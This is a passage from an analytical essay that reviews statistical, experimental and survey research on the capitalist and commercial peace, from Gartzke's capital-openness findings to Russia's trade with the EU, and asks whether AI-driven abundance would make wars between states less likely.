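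The same study also found that when the slower-growing of two neighbours grew faster by one standard deviation, the chance of a dispute fell from 9.3% to 8.6%. This is consistent with the abundance argument, but the effect is small and comes from growth that had already happened. Drexler's argument, like Copeland's theory of trade, depends on what leaders expect. A country's growth over the past three years may be a poor guide to its leaders' expectations if they believe AI is about to transform its economy.

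## Statistical studies of capital markets, wealth and conflict

Capitalist peace theory attributes peace to wealth and capital markets, whether or not states trade much with each other. In its best-known statistical test, Erik Gartzke found that pairs of states with open capital markets had far fewer militarized disputes. Wealthier pairs had fewer disputes if they were neighbours but more if they were far apart.

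### Gartzke's results

In *The Capitalist Peace*, Gartzke studied all pairs of states from 1950 to 1992. He began with variables from earlier research, including trade and democracy, and added measures of economic development, financial openness and how similarly two governments voted at the United Nations.

The figures for financial openness come from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which records eight kinds of government restriction on moving money across borders. These include limits on investment abroad and rules that make exporters hand over the foreign currency they earn. Scores range from 0 for a country with all eight restrictions to 8 for a country with none. Each pair of countries gets the lower of its two scores, on the assumption that the more closed country determines how far the two are integrated.

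In Gartzke's last model, the coefficient for financial openness is −0.247, so each extra point on the index multiplies the odds of a dispute by e^(−0.247), or 0.78, a fall of about 22%. This compounds over six or seven points, so the least integrated pairs face roughly five times the risk of the most integrated. Trade and democracy lose statistical significance in the same model.

Development lowers the risk of a dispute between neighbours but raises it between distant states. Among neighbours, the risk is about 2.5 times higher for the poorest pairs than for the richest.

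Gartzke argues that wealth changes what states fight over. Land matters less to a country that lives from industry and services, so it has less reason to seize a neighbour's province. But a rich country can afford aircraft carriers and foreign bases, and it acquires interests in places that a poor country could never reach, so it may start to care who governs a country on another continent.

Whether wealth reduces a country's total number of disputes depends on how many distant states it can reach. Suppose a country has four neighbours, each with a 4% yearly chance of a dispute with it, and can reach 20 distant states, each with a 0.1% chance. It can expect 0.18 disputes a year. If wealth divides the first risk by 2.5 and doubles the second, the total falls to 0.10. But if the country could reach 100 distant states, the total would stay at about 0.26, because the extra distant disputes would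 cancel the fall in local ones. The doubling and the starting figures are invented for illustration.

### How market losses could make a threat believable

The simplest explanation for the link between open markets and peace is opportunity cost. Investors dislike war, so a country that depends on their money loses more by fighting. Gartzke and colleagues rejected this explanation in their 2001 article, arguing that a rival would take advantage of the country's reluctance to fight.

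They illustrate the argument with a version of Fearon's quarrel over $100, in which A and B are equally likely to win a fight. Fighting costs A $20. It costs B between $0 and $40, and only B knows how much. A makes an offer, and B either accepts it or fights.

In their example, A offers $30. B expects to win $50 on average by fighting, minus the cost, so it accepts the offer if fighting would cost at least $20. If every cost from $0 to $40 is equally likely, B fights half the time. Now suppose that each side earns $10 from trade as long as they do not fight. This makes B more reluctant to fight and willing to accept $10 less, so A lowers its offer to $20, and B still fights half the time.

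Gartzke and colleagues conclude that opportunity costs generally do not affect the chance of a fight. Their own example does not support this if A chooses the offer that gives it the most on average:

| | A's offer to B | Chance of a fight | A's average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trade, offer in the example | $30 | 50% | $50 |
| No trade, A's best offer | $40 | 25% | $52.50 |
| Trade worth $10 to each, offer in the example | $20 | 50% | $60 |
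| Trade worth $10 to each, A's best offer | $40 | None | $70 |

A also loses its $10 from trade if B refuses, so it has a reason to make a safer offer. If only B earned the $10, A's best offer would be $35 and the chance of a fight would be 12.5%. Half of B's extra reluctance to fight would then get A better terms, and the other half would make a fight less likely. Gartzke and colleagues are right that a rival can exploit a state's fear of losing money, but wrong to conclude that the fear has no effect on the risk of war.

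Their alternative is Fearon's costly signalling, in which a government shows that it is serious by doing something a bluffer would find too expensive. Suppose an island is worth 100 to a determined government and 20 to a bluffing one. If threats are free, both governments will make them, and the rival learns nothing. If a threat frightens away investment worth 30, only the determined government will make it. The rival can then offer better terms, and neither side has to fight to find out how much the other values the island.

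On this view, open capital markets help because they react quickly. Investors who expect trouble sell or demand a higher return, and everyone can see prices change. A state with a closed economy has fewer ways to show determination without using its army. The theory predicts that states with open markets will still quarrel but settle more of their quarrels without force. Gartzke and colleagues cite an earlier study by Gartzke and Dong-Joon Jo, which found that pairs of liberal states had fewer militarized conflicts but more conflicts of other kinds.

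A signal works best if it also hurts the rival. Gartzke and colleagues note that a man could prove his determination by cutting off his own arm, but he would then be in a worse position to bargain. One of their two historical examples of a signal that hurt the other side is the Moroccan crisis of 1911. They think the French and British withdrawals from German banks showed Germany how determined its opponents were, because the withdrawals endangered the gold standard, a currency system that all three countries valued.

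The other example is the Suez crisis of 1956. Britain and France attacked Egypt on 31 October, after it nationalised the Suez Canal. The American government began to sell pounds on 5 November, and told Britain that it would keep selling and block British access to IMF funds unless Britain withdrew. Britain ordered a ceasefire the next day. Its reserves fell by 15% within a month.

Financial pressure explains both cases at least as well as market signals do. Britain could have given way because it could not afford to lose its reserves, whether or not it learned anything about American determination from the sale of pounds. The United States was also very unlikely to go to war with Britain over Suez, as Gartzke and colleagues partly acknowledge, so the episode is weak evidence that a market signal replaced a war between them.

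### What the 2001 study measured

Gartzke and colleagues tested their theory using data from 1951 to 1985 on pairs of states that were neighbours or included a major power. They counted only the start of each militarized dispute, because a five-year dispute is a single decision to fight.

They used the IMF index and added foreign direct investment, the money that companies put into factories and businesses abroad, as a share of GDP. For two neighbours that were average in other respects, they estimated a 1.05% chance of a new dispute each year. If both measures of capital integration were one standard deviation higher, the chance fell to 0.28%.

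This effect is much larger than most studies find for trade, but it is based on far less data. Only 2,133 of the 20,990 dyad-years in the full sample have figures for investment and all the other variables. As a check, Gartzke and colleagues filled the gaps in their main economic figures first with high values and then with low ones, and report largely the same results for those figures. This makes the finding more credible, but it doesn't replace the missing records.

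States that tied their currencies to the same foreign currency had fewer disputes with each other in the larger samples, but the estimate from the smallest sample was too imprecise to trust. States that tied their currency directly to another state's tended to have more disputes with that state. Gartzke and colleagues suggest that some of these ties were left over from colonial rule and that the weaker country resented them. If they are right, a financial link can reflect an old grievance as well as give states a reason to keep the peace.

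Trade had no significant effect even in their first model, before they added any financial variables, so their results do not show that finance explains an apparent effect of trade. But in the two small samples with investment figures, more trade was associated with fewer disputes.

None of this tests signalling directly, because the data do not record whether governments sent signals or how their rivals interpreted them. Gartzke and colleagues inferred that signalling explained their results because they believed that opportunity costs could not change the number of disputes. But as the $100 example shows, opportunity costs can reduce the risk of a fight, so their statistics are compatible with either explanation or both.

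### The missing communist countries

The claim that capitalism explains the peace between democracies has attracted the most criticism. In Gartzke's 2007 study, the sample shrinks by 41%, from 282,287 to 166,140 dyad-years, as he adds variables. If democracy matters in the first sample but not in the second, the new variables may account for its effect, or the missing cases may be the ones in which democracy mattered.

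Dafoe (2011), in *Statistical Critiques of the Democratic Peace*, identified three problems that together produced Gartzke's result on democracy:

- The smaller sample leaves out certain communist countries and everything before 1966.
- Gartzke controlled for the region in which countries lie.
- He misspecified the controls for time.

The first problem is that the data leave out the Soviet Union, which was not a member of the IMF, the source of the figures on financial openness. For a study of war and peace between 1950 and 1992, this removes one side of the Cold War, including many of the hostile pairs of countries that researchers would compare with pairs of democracies. If the remaining pairs are all fairly peaceful, democracies will no longer stand out as peaceful.

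Regional controls can have a similar effect. Many democracies were in Western Europe, so estimating a separate level of risk for each region may understate how much democracy contributed to peace. Omitting these controls may overstate democracy's contribution, because Western Europe also had American protection. Controls for time matter because two states that fought last year are more likely to fight again than two that have been at peace for decades. If an equation misstates how this risk declines over time, its estimates for other factors that change slowly, including political systems, can also be wrong.

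The first problem had already appeared in the 2001 study. The less democratic state's score clearly mattered in the first model but not in the second, which added the currency variables. Data for those variables began only in 1966, so including them halved the sample. The check on missing economic data does not show whether the added variables or the smaller sample caused the difference.

Gartzke's next argument against the democratic peace, made with Weisiger in *Permanent Friends?* (2012), did not depend on capital markets. *Permanent Friends?* argued that a shared trait matters most when it is rare. Democracies had good reason to stay on friendly terms when they were few and autocracies were powerful, but being a democracy should matter less as democracies become more common. This argument does not answer Dafoe's objections to the 2007 sample. According to PoliSciData's *Democratic Peace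 Holds After Correcting Data and Imputation Errors*, Dafoe, John Oneal and Bruce Russett later reanalysed the published version, and the democratic peace held.

*Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace* (2021) estimates how strong an unknown factor would have to be to explain the whole link between democracy and peace. Statisticians used the same reasoning in the 1950s, when some people suggested that a hidden trait might cause both smoking and lung cancer. If smokers get lung cancer nine times as often as non-smokers, a trait that explained the entire difference would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. The paper finds that the factor behind democracy and peace would have to be 47 times as common among pairs of democracies as among other pairs of states, which by this standard makes the link at least five times as robust as the one between smoking and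 lung cancer.

The figure of 47 is for wars, and it depends on how researchers classify democracies. For all militarized disputes, the corresponding figure is about 2.5. Financial openness falls short even of that, because it is about 1.3 times as common among pairs of democracies as among other pairs. Financial openness was a possible explanation only in the 1980s, and only for disputes under Gartzke's own measure of democracy. The comparison with smoking also leaves out problems that smoking studies do not have. Pairs of countries are not independent in the way patients are, since the same democracy appears in dozens of pairs.

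Dafoe is therefore probably right that capitalism does not explain away the democratic peace. Open capital markets could still have an effect of their own, reducing disputes among democracies and dictatorships alike, and the critics' results do not rule this out.

### Did anyone read the signals?

Dafoe and Kelsey (2014), in *Observing the capitalist peace*, accept that countries with open capital markets tend to have fewer disputes and wars, and examine whether signalling is the reason. They chose six crises in which signalling was most likely to occur and leave evidence, and searched media reports, government documents and other sources. If the theory is right, people on the other side should have noticed that a government was accepting market losses and concluded that the government was serious.

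They found that signals of this kind may operate in major conflicts but are unlikely to explain much of the link between open markets and peace. Six cases is a small sample, and a minister can draw a conclusion from a falling share price without writing it down. But the evidence should have been easiest to find in these crises, so its weakness counts against the theory more than it would in six crises chosen at random.

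Timing may be part of the difficulty. A sell-off shows a government's determination only if the rival attributes it to the crisis and it comes before governments have committed themselves. The 1914 sell-off came after they had done so.

If signalling explains little, something else must connect open markets with peace. It could be opportunity cost, or governments may open their markets because they already feel safe, much as companies trade more where they expect no war. A government that expects a conflict has good reason to stop money from leaving, and it may impose controls years before fighting starts. Measuring openness a year before a dispute, as the 2001 study does, would therefore not rule out this second explanation.

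### Mousseau's theory of contracts

The political scientist Michael Mousseau also thinks that capitalism brings peace, but he looks at how citizens make a living rather than at investors. In many poor countries, people depend on relatives, landlords or political bosses for work and protection. They do well by being loyal to their group, and may gain if it takes something from another group. People who live by making contracts with strangers instead want those strangers to be free to deal with them, and want a state that enforces the deals fairly.

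Mousseau (2012), in *Capitalist Development and Civil War*, argues that an economy in which most citizens live this way creates a widespread preference for freedom, peace and the democratic rule of law. He found no civil war, insurgency or rebellion in any such economy from 1961 to 2001. But these countries were also among the richest and best governed in the world, so their wealth or good government could also explain the peace.

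Mousseau therefore tried to separate contracts from wealth. He used Granger tests, which check whether adding one variable's past values improves a prediction of another variable based on its own past. Past market capitalism helped to predict later income, but past income did not help to predict later market capitalism. On this evidence, countries that build economies on contracts become rich, but becoming rich in other ways does not necessarily lead countries to build such economies. Granger tests can't rule out that a third influence, such as good courts, raises both but affects contracts first.

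In his work on wars between states, Mousseau measured contracts by spending on life insurance. People who buy life insurance pay a company for decades and trust it to pay their families after they die, which makes sense only where contracts with strangers are reliable. Many countries have no good figures, so researchers have to estimate the missing ones. Dafoe, Oneal and Russett also reanalysed Mousseau's claim that contracts explain the democratic peace. PoliSciData reports that they still found a peace between democracies after correcting errors in the data and in the estimates for missing values.

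A rich oil exporter might welcome foreign capital but pay its citizens from state revenue. Gartzke's financial results suggest that this openness would help keep it out of disputes. Mousseau would expect much less restraint, because its citizens depend on the ruler's favour. Both theories, however, give reasons to doubt that wealth brings peace regardless of its source.

### Which findings apply to AI abundance

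Gartzke's result on development concerns greater wealth most directly, but it gives the abundance argument the weakest support. It suggests that neighbours will quarrel less over land as they develop, which fits Drexler's expectation that territorial disputes will come to seem trivial. But the United States and China are not neighbours, and greater development was associated with more disputes between distant states.

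This does not mean that AI wealth would push the United States and China towards war. Wealth probably raises the number of distant disputes partly by letting states reach places they could not reach before, and these two can already reach each other. Other countries would be more affected. If AI made drones, ships and satellites cheap, dozens of states that can now threaten only their neighbours might become able to threaten distant countries, and might develop interests farther from home.

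Even the richest countries in Gartzke's data were very poor compared with those Drexler imagines, and applying a trend from 1950 to 1992 to a thousandfold increase in resources is little better than guessing. The evidence linking growth to peace is somewhat stronger than the evidence for wealth. In the larger samples of the 2001 study, pairs of countries had fewer new disputes when the slower-growing member grew faster, but the effect was no longer clear in the smaller samples with investment figures. Causation may also run from peace to investment, because companies invest more when they expect peace.

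Schneider (2013) recommends that researchers separate the effects of a country's level of development or openness from the effects of changes in it. The distinction matters a great deal for AI. A country that has been rich for 50 years has had time to settle its borders and build alliances, while one that becomes equally rich in five years may still have its old quarrels and far more power to pursue them. Most of the estimates compare levels, so they are better evidence about the effects of being rich than about the effects of becoming rich.

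Gartzke and colleagues make one exception to their argument about opportunity cost that supports Drexler's argument. If a state would lose more from a war than the disputed prize is worth, it will prefer any settlement to fighting. For example, a state that would lose $1,000 by fighting over $100 would rather give up the whole $100. They thought economic losses would rarely be this large except in minor disputes. AI abundance could make them this large even in major disputes, if states would forfeit that abundance by fighting.

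But its rival may know this and demand the whole $100. If both states expect the $1,000, they are playing Chicken, as Germany and Russia were in 1914, and either may bluff, hoping the other will give way first.

Signalling could make such bluffs easier to recognise, but only if investors are independent of the government and free to sell when a threat frightens them. While AI companies are raising money from private investors in many countries, a government that threatened war might see their share prices fall within hours. Once AI in state-owned data centres produces most of a state's income, there may be no such investors. The government could then make the same threat without any immediate loss, so the threat would not help its rival judge whether it was bluffing.

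A government could also protect its favoured companies from losses, or close the markets, as happened across Europe in 1914. China already restricts the movement of capital, so the US-China pair would score low on Gartzke's index however open American markets were. The strongest financial result therefore gives little reason for confidence that the two countries will stay at peace, unless China's markets open further.

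The size of the loss also matters. In the island example, a government that valued the island at 100 would accept a market loss of 30, but one that valued it at 20 would not. If AI raised both values tenfold, to 1,000 and 200, both governments would accept a loss of 30, so accepting it would no longer distinguish them. Market losses would have to grow with the stakes to remain informative. They might if most wealth were in traded shares, but not if governments held most of it.

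Mousseau's theory is the least encouraging for a world in which AI does nearly all the work. If contracts at work make citizens want peace and impartial law, mass automation could eliminate those contracts even as incomes rise. People who live on state payments would depend on whoever controls the payments, much like the citizens of an oil monarchy. Mousseau's finding that income does not lead to market capitalism suggests that larger payments would not replace the effect of those contracts.

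How far this worry applies depends on who owns the machines. If citizens held shares in AI companies and could sell them freely and sue companies that cheated them, many would still depend on contracts with strangers and on courts to enforce them. A government that paid everybody the same income could leave them just as rich but with much less reason to care whether contracts were enforced.

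## Price shocks, laboratory games and surveys

Countries with open capital markets differ from closed ones in many other ways, so it is hard to isolate the effect of wealth or finance by comparing them. Some researchers instead study changes that the people affected did not cause, such as a jump in the world price of oil. Others randomly assign people to different versions of a game or survey question. Both methods identify causes more reliably than most comparisons between countries, but the people studied are mainly guerrillas, students and ordinary citizens, and none of them was deciding whether to fight a great power.

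### Wages and loot in Colombia

Growth can discourage fighting by giving people more to lose, or encourage it by giving fighters more to steal. Researchers could try to separate the two effects in Colombia because the prices of oil and coffee, two of its main exports, moved sharply during a civil war involving guerrillas, paramilitaries and the army.

Dube and Vargas (2013), in *Choques en los Precios de los Productos Básicos y Conflicto Civil*, compared Colombian municipalities between 1988 and 2005. A fall in the coffee price hurts a municipality with many coffee farms much more than one with none. If violence then rises more in the coffee-growing municipality, the price is a likely cause, since a change in national politics would probably have affected both.

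Coffee prices fell by 68% between 1997 and 2003. Wages fell in the municipalities that grew more coffee, and violence there rose compared with other places. An early draft of the study estimated that the price fall caused 4% more guerrilla attacks, 7% more paramilitary attacks, 8% more clashes and 6% more casualties in the average coffee municipality. These effects are modest for such a large fall in price, so the war had other causes too.

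Oil prices had the opposite effect. When they rose, violence and local government revenue both increased more in the oil region than elsewhere.

Dube and Vargas attribute the difference to who receives the money. Growing coffee takes many workers, so a lower price means lower wages, and a farmhand gives up less by joining an armed group. Producing oil takes few workers, so a higher price does little for wages, but it raises local government revenue, which armed groups can steal or extort. The same pattern held in six other agricultural and natural resource sectors, so the result is less likely to be due to some peculiarity of coffee or oil.

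Income from AI may resemble oil income more than coffee income. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, of which workers earn 60 and property owners earn 40. AI then raises output to 1,000 but cuts the workers' share to 5%, so workers earn 50 and owners earn 950. The country is ten times richer, but wages have fallen and there is far more to steal. Each of those two changes was associated with more violence in Colombia.

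A government could tax the owners and pay everybody a dividend. That would prevent poverty, but it might not discourage people from joining a rebellion as well as a wage does. A farmhand has to leave his job to fight, but he could keep collecting a dividend unless the government knew he had joined the rebels and stopped paying him.

The comparison with oil also has limits. Armed groups were already operating in Colombia and could reach local budgets. A state in firm control of its territory could protect a data centre much better. There is also evidence that higher export prices reduce civil war overall. Ciccone (2019), in *International Commodity Prices and Civil War Outbreak*, studied sub-Saharan Africa since 1980 and added up the effects of price changes in the current year and the two years before. All 18 versions of the estimate linked higher prices to fewer outbreaks of civil war. This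 does not contradict the Colombian result, because a country's exports usually include some goods that employ many people and some that employ few. But it suggests that sudden wealth does not generally cause civil war, and that the danger depends on the kind of wealth.

The finding about wages applies poorly to war between states. A guerrilla recruit compares his pay with what he could earn on a farm, but a government can pay, tax or conscript its citizens whatever their wages. The finding about loot is more relevant, since governments can also want what other states have.

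### Oil near a border

Caselli, Morelli and Rohner (2015), in *The geography of interstate resource wars*, looked for this motive among states by measuring how far oilfields are from international borders. They expected conflict between two countries to be more likely when at least one has oil, when the oil is close to the border, and, if both have oil, when one country's fields are closer to the border than the other's.

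The last prediction is the least obvious. Two countries with oil at their shared border can be safer neighbours than a country with oil and a country without. Suppose a war is equally likely to move the border a few miles in either direction. If country A has oil worth 10 just inside its border and B has none, B has an even chance of gaining 10 and no oil to lose, so it gains 5 on average before counting the cost of fighting. If B has an equally valuable field on its own side, it also has an even chance of losing 10, so its average gain falls to zero.

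In *Asymmetric oil*, an article about their research, Caselli and colleagues report that when one country has oil near its border with a country that has none, conflict is three to four times as likely as when neither has oil.

Geology is good evidence because governments didn't choose where oil formed. But they drew many of the borders, some perhaps to take in known oilfields, and companies may avoid exploring land that two states dispute. Both could distort the comparison, though reduced exploration would probably make the effect look smaller than it is.

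The result may still be compatible with the reluctance of powerful states to conquer weak oil producers, which Coe and Markowitz set out to explain. Pushing a border back a few miles requires a much smaller war than occupying a country, and a neighbour can attempt it without a navy or overseas bases.

The most useful finding for AI is that peace depends on whether one country has something valuable within a rival's reach while the rival has nothing comparable to lose. The abundance argument instead treats total wealth as the main influence on peace. Two countries with similar AI industries would both put them at risk by going to war, but a country without one would have less to lose, like the neighbour without oil.

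Companies could reduce the danger by building data centres hundreds of miles from the nearest hostile border, but oilfields and deposits of minerals such as lithium and copper can't be moved. If AI makes such minerals more valuable, the oil evidence would therefore apply better to disputes over them than to disputes over computers. That evidence also concerns wealth that an invader can use after taking it, and an invader may not be able to use a captured data centre.

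### Games about the future

Drexler expects states with very good prospects to avoid risking them. Theories of commitment problems give reasons to expect more fighting instead, and two laboratory experiments have tested these theories.

McBride and Skaperdas paired 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, to compete for a prize of 100 points a round. Each player first paid 30 points, which stood for the cost of arms. If both chose to split the prize, each was left with 20 points, and would get the same in any later round. If either chose to fight, the fight destroyed 30 points of that round's prize and the computer picked a winner at random. After paying for arms, the winner gained 40 points that round and the loser lost 30. From then on, the winner collected all 100 points in every round and no longer paid for arms, while the loser got nothing. The instructions were neutrally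 worded, with no mention of war.

The researchers varied the chance that there would be another round:

| Chance of another round | Average points from settling | Average points from fighting | Choices to fight | Pairs in which both settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 50% | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 75% | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

Players fought much more often when the game was likely to continue, although raising the chance of it continuing from 50% to 75% made little further difference. Fighting lost them points in the first round, but the winner then didn't have to put points into arms in any later round.

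Afterwards, the researchers asked the students whether a higher chance of another round had made them more likely to fight, and why. Of the 52 who said it had and could explain the reason, 67% had played as the theory predicted, compared with 20% of the others. Some students may have worked out the reason only after playing. Even so, the players who understood their interests best seem to have fought more in this game, contrary to Angell's view that people would fight less once they understood their interests.

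The game exaggerates the incentive to fight. In peace, the two players spend 60 of the 100 points on arms, while McBride and Skaperdas put average military spending in 2007 at about 2.5% of GDP. If the players spent 2.5 points instead of 60, fighting would be better than peace only when the chance of another round was above 92%, up from 33%, which means about 13 rounds on average. Governments may well look that far ahead if a round is a year, but their incentive to fight is much weaker than the students' was.

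War in the game also does fairly little lasting damage, because the full prize returns in the next round. If a fight permanently reduced the prize, players with a 75% chance of another round would do better to settle whenever fighting destroyed more than 45% of it. *The Costs of Conflict*, which describes a follow-up experiment, changes the model so that better-armed opponents do more damage when they fight, and finds that cooperation is then more likely. That assumption is realistic, especially for states with nuclear weapons.

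In McBride and Skaperdas's model, the effect of a richer future, as distinct from a longer one, depends on how spending on arms changes. If each side always spends 30 points on arms and the chance of another round is 75%, settling becomes the better choice once the prize exceeds 600 points. A fight destroys 30% of the prize, so the loss from fighting grows with the prize, while spending on arms under peace stays the same. This supports Drexler.

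But if the players can choose how much to spend on arms, they spend more as the prize grows, and its size no longer affects whether they do better by fighting. When each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spent on arms, and a fight destroys 30% of a round's prize, fighting is more profitable than peace if the chance of another round is above a third, whether the prize is 100 points or 100,000. In this model, abundance makes peace more attractive only if rivals don't raise their arms spending in proportion to their new wealth. They may find it harder to hold back if that wealth comes from computers and robots that an army can also use.

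In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley (2011) tested Fearon's argument that a declining state may attack before its rival grows stronger. One player proposed how to divide a prize worth 1, and the other could accept or reject the offer. If the responder rejected it, each player lost 0.2 and a lottery decided who controlled the prize permanently. The proposer had a 30% chance of winning the lottery in the first round and a 70% chance in later rounds, so the responder, like the declining state, would soon be much weaker.

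Tingley gave 36 students a 30% chance of another round and another 36 a 70% chance. According to the theory, responders in the first group should accept an offer of 0.73, while those in the second should reject even an offer of the whole prize. The students played two full sets of matches. In the second set, after they had gained some experience, they rejected these shares of first-round offers:

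| First-round offers | 30% chance of another round | 70% chance of another round |
|---|---|---|
| All offers | 51% | 63% |
| Offers of at least 0.5 | 45% | 61% |
| Offers of at least 0.7 | 35% | 61% |

The difference for all offers could be due to chance, but the difference for generous offers is very unlikely to be. Generous offers matter most, because a low offer gives the responder a reason to refuse regardless of what happens later.

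The theory predicts the direction of the change much better than the amount of fighting. Responders with a short future rejected a third of the generous offers, although the theory predicted that they would accept any above 0.73. Responders with a long future accepted 39%, although the theory predicted that they would accept none. Some players may have been angry, cautious or confused, as governments can also be.

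Other evidence suggests that people can overcome some commitment problems. In the experiment in *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution*, players often avoided conflict by accepting the nonbinding result of a procedure for settling their dispute.

The players in these games were students who stood to lose only a few dollars. Tingley sees no clear reason why heads of government would respond to a longer future in the opposite way, and thinks people with more experience of shifting power might follow the theory more closely. He is probably right about the direction, but leaders also have to consider deaths, their own survival in office and possible nuclear retaliation, any of which could outweigh the advantage of fighting early. The experiments show that the incentive affects real people's choices, but not that it would be strong enough to start a war between great powers.

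How well the games fit an AI-rich world also depends on where the wealth comes from. In both games, the winner keeps collecting the whole prize without the loser's help. This fits wealth from trade poorly, because a ruined neighbour buys and sells very little. It fits income from minerals and machines better, if the winner can keep the machines running. The results therefore deserve more weight the more AI wealth comes as income from capital.

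### Would the public accept a rival's larger gain?

A government offered a peaceful deal that would make its country much richer and its rival richer still might worry about its own voters as well as its security. In *Is More Always Better?* (1998), Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked 257 students, faculty and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between two imaginary worlds with the same prices. They would earn $50,000 a year in the first, while other people earned $25,000, and $100,000 in the second, while other people earned $200,000. About half chose the first world, giving up half their income to earn more than other people.

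Their respondents compared themselves with others in their own society, and they might care less about foreigners. Mutz and Kim (2017), in *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, tested this with a survey experiment, in which researchers show randomly chosen groups different versions of a question. They described a trade policy to 2,350 Americans. Some read that both the United States and its trading partner would gain jobs, some that the United States would gain jobs and the partner would lose them, and the rest read the reverse.

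People cared a great deal about American jobs. Only 22% were in favour when one American would lose a job and 1,000 people abroad would gain one. On average, however, they did not seem to mind whether the partner gained or lost jobs. Support on a four-point scale was almost the same either way, at 2.78 and 2.74.

This average combined two opposite reactions. Two to three months before the experiment, Mutz and Kim had measured social dominance orientation, a preference for some groups to rank above others. People who scored below the median preferred the policy that helped both countries, while those above it preferred the one that hurt the partner country, even though the United States gained the same number of jobs either way. About half of the sample already believed that one country gains jobs from trade at another's expense, and they also preferred the policy that hurt the partner. Only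 11% believed that trade creates jobs in both countries.

This design is hard to interpret because a trading partner's loss can please people who want their country to be ahead and upset people who don't want to hurt anyone. A later experiment separated these reactions. In August 2018, during the trade war between the United States and China, researchers told 1,733 Americans that removing limits on imports would benefit both the United States and its trading partner, and asked how much they supported it. When the researchers added that China would gain significantly more, average support fell by 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 6. It fell by only 0.29 when the partner was an unnamed country, a drop that could be due to chance.

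Other respondents read about new import limits that would benefit Americans and hurt the other country. Support fell by 0.80 for the unnamed country and by 0.57 for China when the researchers added that the other country would lose more than America gained. So these Americans disliked falling behind China but were reluctant to do it serious harm. This is mildly encouraging, because a public that minds being overtaken may still oppose an attack that would prevent it.

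Republicans may be less reluctant. *Will Republican voters punish Trump for a trade war with China* (2019), an article on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, describes an experiment with 576 Americans in autumn 2018. Republicans were willing to support tariffs that harmed the American economy, but their support depended heavily on believing that China would suffer more. This is close to accepting a loss for a relative gain, although some of them may have seen the tariffs as a temporary way to get a better deal.

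Nguyen, Sattler and Schweinberger (2022) argue that people in a declining power worry more about unequal gains than people in a rising one, and will therefore be more critical of economic cooperation. They studied this with parallel surveys in China and the United States. If they are right, a sudden lead in AI could change which country's public objects to a deal, because a country that had been catching up might now expect to stay ahead.

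None of these surveys offered wealth on the scale Drexler imagines. A person who would give up half an income to be ahead of the neighbours might not give up an income 200 times as large. A drop of 0.71 on a seven-point scale is also much weaker than a refusal, and people can dislike a trade policy without supporting a war. The results show that many people notice what a rival gains, but they don't show how much wealth those people would sacrifice to stop it.

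The form of the wealth could matter as much as the amount. Mutz and Kim expressed gains as jobs because Americans judge trade mainly by its effect on employment. Average support was 69% higher when the United States gained jobs than when it lost them. An AI agreement might raise national income while reducing employment, with most of the gain going to the owners of machines. Many voters could then see it as a loss for their country, regardless of what the rival received. A government that wanted their support would have to give them a visible share of the income.

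Public opinion does not settle such questions by itself. Leaders choose which deals to offer and how to describe them, and Chinese leaders do not face competitive national elections. Politicians can also persuade voters that a rival's gain is harmless or threatening. High social dominance scores would matter more among leaders than among the public. People who compete for the highest offices may well care more about rank than the average citizen does, but a survey of the general public cannot show this.

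## Trade between rivals, from the Ukraine war to AI chips

Governments have recently risked far more in their dealings with rivals than students in a laboratory or survey respondents, who risk very little by refusing a good deal. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 although the European Union was its largest trading partner. Since that year, the United States and China have restricted each other's access to chips and minerals that both need. These choices are evidence of how much weight leaders give to trade that enriches their countries.

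People who say that trade brings peace may mean that trading partners will not fight, that they will bully each other less, or that they will go on depending on each other. Any of these can happen without the others. Two countries may never go to war, yet each may regularly threaten to cut off trade while quietly reducing its dependence on the other.

### The optimism of the 1990s and 2000s

In 1996 the American columnist Thomas Friedman wrote that no two countries had fought each other once both had McDonald's restaurants. He repeated the claim, half in jest, in *The Lexus and the Olive Tree* (1999). He reasoned that a country that could support a burger chain had a sizeable middle class, and that its people would rather queue for burgers than fight. This reasoning was closer to capitalist peace theory than to commercial peace theory.

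This was weak evidence even then, because wars between states were rare and many of the restaurants were new. Wars between countries with a McDonald's soon followed. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia, and India and Pakistan fought in Kashmir. Russia and Georgia fought in 2008. In *The World Is Flat* (2005), Friedman argued instead that two countries making parts for the same company, such as the computer maker Dell, would not fight while both remained in its supply chain. China and Taiwan were his main example.

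German governments had a policy of *Wandel durch Handel*, or change through trade. In 1970 West Germany agreed to supply steel pipes to the Soviet Union in exchange for gas. The gas kept coming through the crises of the later Cold War, and German politicians reasonably concluded that Moscow was a dependable supplier. They also hoped that trade would make Russia freer and more law-abiding. Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 damaged that hope, but the next year European companies agreed to help build Nord Stream 2, a second pair of gas pipelines under the Baltic Sea.

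The Baltic route strengthened ties between Germany and Russia partly by weakening one between Russia and Ukraine. In the 2000s about four fifths of the gas Russia sold to Europe crossed Ukraine, so a war there would have endangered Russia's own exports. By 2021 the share had fallen to less than a third.

### What Russia stood to lose, and what it lost

Eurostat's *EU trade with Russia* (2026) gives Russia's share of what EU countries bought from outside the EU:

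| EU imports | Russia's share before the invasion | Russia's share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural gas, other than liquefied | 45% (2021) | 16% |
| Liquefied natural gas | 21% (2021) | 16% |
| Petroleum oils | 29% (early 2021) | 1% (last quarter) |
| Nickel | 41% (early 2021) | 22% (last quarter) |
| All goods | 9.2% (early 2022) | 1.0% (last quarter) |

Russia depended on Europe even more. The EU accounted for 37% of Russia's trade in goods in 2020 and was its largest foreign investor. The Russian central bank had about $630 billion in reserves and kept roughly half where Western governments could freeze it.

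Russia still invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Its leaders have published no record of their calculations, so explanations are partly guesswork, but several facts help explain the decision. The two countries no longer traded much with each other, and Russia's share of Ukraine's exports had fallen from almost a quarter in 2013 to about 5% in 2021. Most of the trade that Russia risked was with countries it did not plan to fight, and it would lose that trade only if those countries decided to end it.

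The Kremlin had reasons to doubt that Europe would break off trade. Europe had responded mildly when Russia seized Crimea, and Germany got more than half its imported gas from Russia. When both sides depend more on trade, a break does more damage but can also become less likely. Suppose a break would cost Russia 50 and Russia puts the chance at 60%, so it expects to lose 30. Now suppose trade doubles and a break would cost 100, but Europe's greater need for gas lowers the chance to 20%. Russia then expects to lose only 20.

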